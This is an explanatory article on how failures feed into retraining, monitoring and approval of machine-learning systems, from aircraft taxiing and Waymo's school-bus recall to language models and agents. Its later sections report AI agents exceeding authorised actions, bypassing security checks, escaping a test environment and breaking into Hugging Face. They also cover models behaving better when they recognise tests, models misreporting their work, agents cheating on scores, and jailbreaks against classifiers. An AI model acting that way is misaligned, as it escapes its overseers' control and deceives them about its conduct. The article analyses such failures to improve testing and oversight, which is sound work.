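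Suppose random tests support an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the old version's failure rate. The developers then replay 3 million independent, representative recordings through both versions, and the outputs never differ enough to matter. By the 3/*n* bound, the probability of such a difference, *P*_differ, is at most 1 in a million. Adding the two bounds gives a failure rate for the new version of at most about 1.1 in 100,000. Each bound has 95% confidence, so their sum has at least 90% confidence.

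The comparison doesn't require correct answers, so developers can use unlabelled recordings. It works well for small changes, such as converting a network for a new processor. It helps less after retraining, because retraining is meant to change the network's behaviour. Wherever the outputs differ, someone has to work out which version was right.

Evidence also goes out of date when only the surroundings change. Kläs and colleagues assume in their stop-sign example that the share of use outside the tested conditions grows over time, because Germany may redesign its signs and new kinds of buildings and vehicles will appear. Suppose this share starts at zero and grows by 0.05 percentage points a year, tests support an upper bound of 0.12% on missed signs, and the limit is 0.2%. If the network always fails outside the tested conditions, the overall bound on missed signs passes the limit after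 about 19 months. Developers can therefore give each claim a date by which they must test again with current data.

### How regulators approve updates

In the United States, a medical-device company normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain changes in advance. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. A plan has three parts, shown here for an imaginary device that detects eye disease:

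- The description of modifications lists the planned changes, such as retraining the network to work with a second model of camera.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release the update. It might require the network to detect at least 85% of cases on new images from five clinics, with no patient group losing more than three percentage points.
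- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, for example that better results with the new camera could come with worse results on the old one.

Under the plan, the company can release the retrained network without another submission, but only if it passes. Retraining it to detect a different disease would require a new review because that would change the device's intended use. A good protocol limits the number of attempts or requires new test data for each one.

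An early example is Caption Guidance, which helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The manufacturer already had a plan for future modifications when the FDA authorised the software in February 2020, as the agency noted in its 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software.

UN Regulation No. 156 covers vehicle software updates in the countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. An authority first audits the manufacturer's procedures for planning, testing, recording and delivering updates, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's type-approval. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extended or new approval. An identification number links the approved functions to their software. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must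 be able to return to the previous version or reach a safe state.

These rules make it possible to know which software a vehicle was running, but they don't specify how much testing a retrained network needs. In the United States, a driverless-car company can update its software without federal approval.

### How operating data return to the argument

UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measures with limits that signal when a specific claim in the assurance case may be false. Suppose a company claims that, after stopping for a school bus, its cars move off too early at most once in 10,000 encounters. The indicator is the rate of early departures in the cars' logs. If there are three in the first 4,000 encounters after an update, the claim is very probably false, even if there have been no crashes. If the claim were true, three or more early departures would occur in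 that many encounters less than 1% of the time.

Incident reports from the public and the police can reveal failures that the company's own sensors missed, but they include only what someone noticed and reported. Monitor alarms are more systematic, and a sudden rise in them may mean that the surroundings have changed or that a monitor built for the old network no longer suits the new one. Alarms can't reveal the failures that a monitor misses, so staff also need to review a random sample of runs without alarms.

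When an indicator passes its limit, developers can revise the assurance case in these steps:

1. Record the event as a defeater against the claim, along with the software version.
2. Find the other claims that rely on the same evidence.
3. Decide whether to restrict the system while the claim is in doubt.
4. Find the cause, then change the system or narrow the claim.
5. Gather new evidence for the changed version, and keep the old case so that an assessor can compare the two.

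### Waymo and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children, with red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives one cause. The software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on.

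This regression came from a feature that had not caused the problem before. Any earlier tests of that feature relied on the old predictions, so they no longer showed how it would behave.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo detected this through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case. NHTSA learned of the wider problem from the media. On 17 October it opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), after a report about an event in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A Waymo car there had stopped for a bus and then driven around the front of it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA thought earlier incidents of this kind were likely because the fleet was covering about two million miles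 a week.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus, and it made other improvements around school buses. Waymo said it had validated the fix but did not describe the tests. It filed the recall on 10 December. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and reported no collisions.

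Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district wanted Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. In January 2026, its chief safety officer told CBS News that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He also said the district had previously recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. But comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers would require knowing how often each met a stopped school bus.

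Waymo treated some other problems more cautiously. When its cars risked driving into floodwater, it tightened its weather limits while it developed a software fix, according to an NHTSA recall notice (2026). After events that raised concerns about construction zones, it restricted freeway driving until it had found and addressed the causes, according to a separate NHTSA recall report (2026).

The violations around school buses continued. By mid-January, the Austin district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News, and CBS News reported at least four since the November update. A police official at the district complained to The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, while "the Waymos were not learning". *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo collected data on the district's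 buses in December, including different light patterns and conditions. This suggests that the company was also studying how well its cars recognised the signals, a different problem from the one in the recall.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The car had stopped correctly, so a test of the driving software alone could have missed this failure. To catch it, a closed-loop test would have had to include a remote assistant who could answer wrongly.

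The November fix may well have removed the fault that Waymo identified, but that alone would not show that Waymo's cars stay stopped for school buses, which also depends on recognising the signals and on the people who advise the cars. To judge whether the cars stay stopped, NHTSA needed to know how often violations occurred with each software version. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus and which version was running in each incident. It also asked about relevant design changes since March 2020 and the role of remote assistance.

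On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

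How much that record proves depends on the number of encounters with stopped buses. Waymo has said that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, but not how many of those buses were stopped. If 2,000 a week were stopped, about 24 school weeks would give 48,000 such encounters, and the 3/*n* bound would put the rate at no more than about one citation per 16,000 encounters. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and report it, and the first known violation did not lead to one. Waymo also updates its software regularly, so those encounters probably involved several versions.

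## Do these uses carry over to language models and AI agents?

All three uses carry over, but the results are less informative about future failures. A large language model generates text in response to what people type. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run programs, browse websites or send messages over many steps. Developers usually call a stress test of such a system red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make it misbehave.

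| Use of failures | Taxiing system | Language model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Images from conditions in which the network failed | Conversations or tasks in which the model misbehaved, with better responses |
| Monitoring | A classifier that checks camera images | Classifiers that screen requests and answers, or models that review an agent's actions |
| Approval | An assurance case for an aviation authority | A safety case, usually for the company's own release decision |

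TaxiNet's testers could list most of the conditions that mattered, but nobody can list everything people will ask a language model to do. If a developer checks a random sample of conversations from March and finds no failures, the 3/*n* bound holds only for use like that in March. If hospitals start using the same model in April, its operating domain changes.

Specifications for language models and agents are also vaguer. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Component Testing* that a goal such as "use tools safely" is incomplete and depends on context. Reviewers can measure whether an aircraft is 1.6 m from the centreline, but they may disagree about whether an agent had permission to delete an old file.

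### Classifiers against people who adapt

People who want a model to help with something dangerous change their approach in response to its defences, whereas skid marks don't change in response to a monitor that detects them. These people can also share whatever works. A defence that stops 99% of known attacks may therefore stop very few of the attacks used next month.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its model Claude from helping people make chemical and other weapons. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model used the list to generate training examples. To cover known attacks, a program rewrote many of these examples in the style of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. One classifier screens the user's request,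 and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

The team tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the team built a second version and tested it on 10,000 generated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

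Anthropic then opened a public demonstration with eight questions. In one week, 339 people took part and four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% therefore measures how one set of generated attacks fared, not how likely a determined attacker is to succeed. A single working jailbreak can also be used thousands of times.

Other defences have done much worse against attackers who study them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A developer who reports a detection rate should therefore say whether the attackers knew about the defence and how long they had to adapt.

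### Retraining on known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do the retraining for ten alignment failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours.

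The study scored each method on three to five benchmarks for the same failure. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

If a model's answers are truthful in 60% of cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, which is zero if any share is zero, so they had little to gain from a repair that worked on only one kind of test.

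For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods the team selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced the failures in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke them. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. This fits the TaxiNet result, where training on a narrow set of failures did the most damage.

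The check for regressions was fairly lenient. It rejected a method only if the retrained model's 95% confidence interval on a test of knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following fell entirely below the original model's. A method could therefore pass if it caused a small loss on these tests, or if it reduced sycophancy but made the model more deceptive. Separate searches on two larger models did score all ten failures together, and these also found improvements.

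The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison favored the agents. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck helped. The team also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score.

The study is good evidence that retraining can reduce failures that developers already know how to measure. Every failure in it had several public benchmarks, and an agent can't optimise against a failure that nobody has found.

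### When a model recognises the test

Language models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in real use. TaxiNet can't recognize a test, though it may respond differently to simulated and real images.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They tried to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, by giving models written principles against such behaviour and training them to reason about those principles before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13.0% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards. For the smaller o4-mini, the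 rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers showed experimentally that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They concluded that this awareness might explain part of the improvement.

An example with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of cases when it treats the situation as real and 0.2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is about 8%. If training raises recognition to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to about 1.2%, but the rate in real use is still 10%.

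The drop in the actual study was too large to dismiss, and the training may well have changed how the models behave everywhere. But the 0.4% can't be taken as o3's rate in real use, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't establish that rate. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such tracking is easiest when a model writes down its suspicion, because a model that recognises a test without mentioning it would look unaware.

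### Monitoring an agent over a whole task

Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by learning from failures in real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it got around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. In one case, it published results on a public website despite instructions to post them only internally. In another, it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together bypassed a security check.

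OpenAI paused access and used the failures in all the ways described so far. It turned them into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, since losing them had caused some of the failures. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. Staff then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

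The replay shows that the safeguards help with the kinds of failure that prompted them, but it gives little evidence about whether they help with new kinds. OpenAI published no detection or false-alarm rate.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to more activity involving tools. One part of the monitoring system inspects the model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text and passes suspicious cases to other models, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious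 alert is a false alarm.

When OpenAI replayed the July incident with the expanded system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. A new incident in September was a fairer test, because nobody had designed the monitor around it. A model in training reached the live internet, and the monitor was fast enough, raising an alert within 15 minutes. The human fallback was much slower. Although a person began to review the alert three minutes later, the training run stopped only about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

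### Monitors informed by known agent failures

Several 2026 experiments tested whether an agent's past failures can help it notice new ones. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) had language models read records of an agent's work and list its typical mistakes, such as repeating a failed command unchanged. The agent then checked its recent actions against the list at set points in each task.

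On a benchmark of 50 software-bug tasks, an agent called SWE-agent solved 70% with a list of failures tailored to it, 68% with a general list of agent failures, and 60% when it only wrote a critique of its failed attempts. The tailored list therefore beat the general one by a single task. Lists made for six different fields shared only about 14% of their entries, which is a better reason to build a list for each system. However, the experiment measured task completion, and an agent can complete a task unsafely.

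Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, found that agents can learn a great deal from failures without learning to detect them. Their agents wrote programs to play games, manage servers or compile reports, then improved them by studying where the programs failed. The agents also wrote checks meant to detect when the programs' assumptions no longer held. The researchers then changed the environment and counted a failure whenever a program kept less than half its original performance. For programs written by OpenAI's Codex, the table shows the share of failures that raised no alarm.

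| Task | Program's own checks | Simple rule based on results | Monitor built from normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Managing servers | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| Compiling reports | 89% | Not available | 61% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The simple rule raised an alarm when a program's number of successes fell below half its usual level. It did well wherever the program received a signal of its own success, but a program that compiles a report gets no signal of whether the report is correct. The monitor built from normal runs raised alarms after almost any change. In the first three tasks, this included 52% to 69% of the cases where the program still worked, and in Craftax it also raised alarms on most of the days when nothing had changed.

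These percentages are rough. Craftax had only eight failures, and the 95% interval for the first figure in the table runs from 32% to 71%. The agents could usually repair failures that their checks had missed. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 undetected failures in Seaquest and all 55 in report writing. The weak part here was detection, not the fallback as in the TaxiNet system.

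When Cao and colleagues told Codex that only its checks would call it back, the share of missed failures in new programs fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to zero in report writing. Three open models still missed at least 84% of failures. Developers can't assume that an agent that improves from its failures will also write a good monitor, though some agents can when they know its purpose.

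An agent can also become unsafe through a combination of updates that are each safe on their own. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one update adds Bob to a group allowed to use the bank accounts in an agent's memory, and another adds a new account to that memory. Together, the updates give Bob access to an account that nobody meant him to use.

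Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases in updates to an agent's memory, instructions and tools. On one benchmark, 22 of 157 pairs of individually safe updates were unsafe together, as were 19 of 1,243 on a broader one. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though every pair was safe. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, so their monitor checks only the combinations that become active during a task. It reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27% while checking between a fifth and a third of the agent's proposed actions. All the experiments used one language model, so the rates may differ for others.

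### Release decisions and safety cases

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether test results are good enough, whereas an aircraft maker needs an authority's approval. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires sufficient safeguards before the release of any model with High capability in an area that could lead to severe harm, such as cyberattacks. Red-team tests of those safeguards are therefore directly relevant to the release decision.

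Failed tests of a model's behaviour can also stop its release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to exceed its authorised tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later cited the model as an example of one held back to meet safety standards.

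This is a clear case of test failures blocking a product that a company wanted to sell. But the published accounts don't give the failure rates or the limit, so outsiders can't check whether the next model passes by a wide margin or whether the limit has changed. OpenAI also publishes reports of individual cases of misbehaviour, but warns that they don't show how often misbehaviour occurs (The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*).

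A safety case would make the reasoning easier to inspect. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate about how to write one for the most capable AI systems is still new. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation is hard. Its guidelines cover this stage of training, not the release of the finished model.

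In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. Apollo Research will examine four claims, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
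- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims would fit well into an assurance case, and they show how much its parts depend on one another. A red-team search that finds no problems is weak support for the second claim if models recognise the tests. The third claim is only as strong as the monitoring of internal use, which relies partly on the fourth claim.

### Missing links between tests, monitors and rules

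Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems. The largest category, 105 papers, evaluates behaviour. Only 14 deal mainly with whether a system and the evidence about it remain valid over time, although agents may change their memory and tools every day. Work on regulation consists mostly of assurance cases and analyses of the rules, while work on groups of agents relies mainly on benchmarks.

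A single reviewer chose the papers counted here, and the counts don't measure research quality. They suggest that the people who search for failures and the people who study what regulators need are mostly writing separate papers. Mirto and colleagues find the same gap in medicine, where regulators already expect traceable evidence throughout a product's life, but engineers have no agreed way to supply it for agents.

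Suppose a hospital's agent sometimes books a scan using an outdated patient record. A failure search could find the problem, and a monitor could check for it by comparing record dates. To use this evidence in a certification application, the developer would also have to say which safety claim the failure contradicts, how often the monitor catches it before the scan, and which versions of the agent's memory, instructions and tools the tests covered. If the hospital connects the agent to a second records system, the developer has to measure the monitor's detection rate again.
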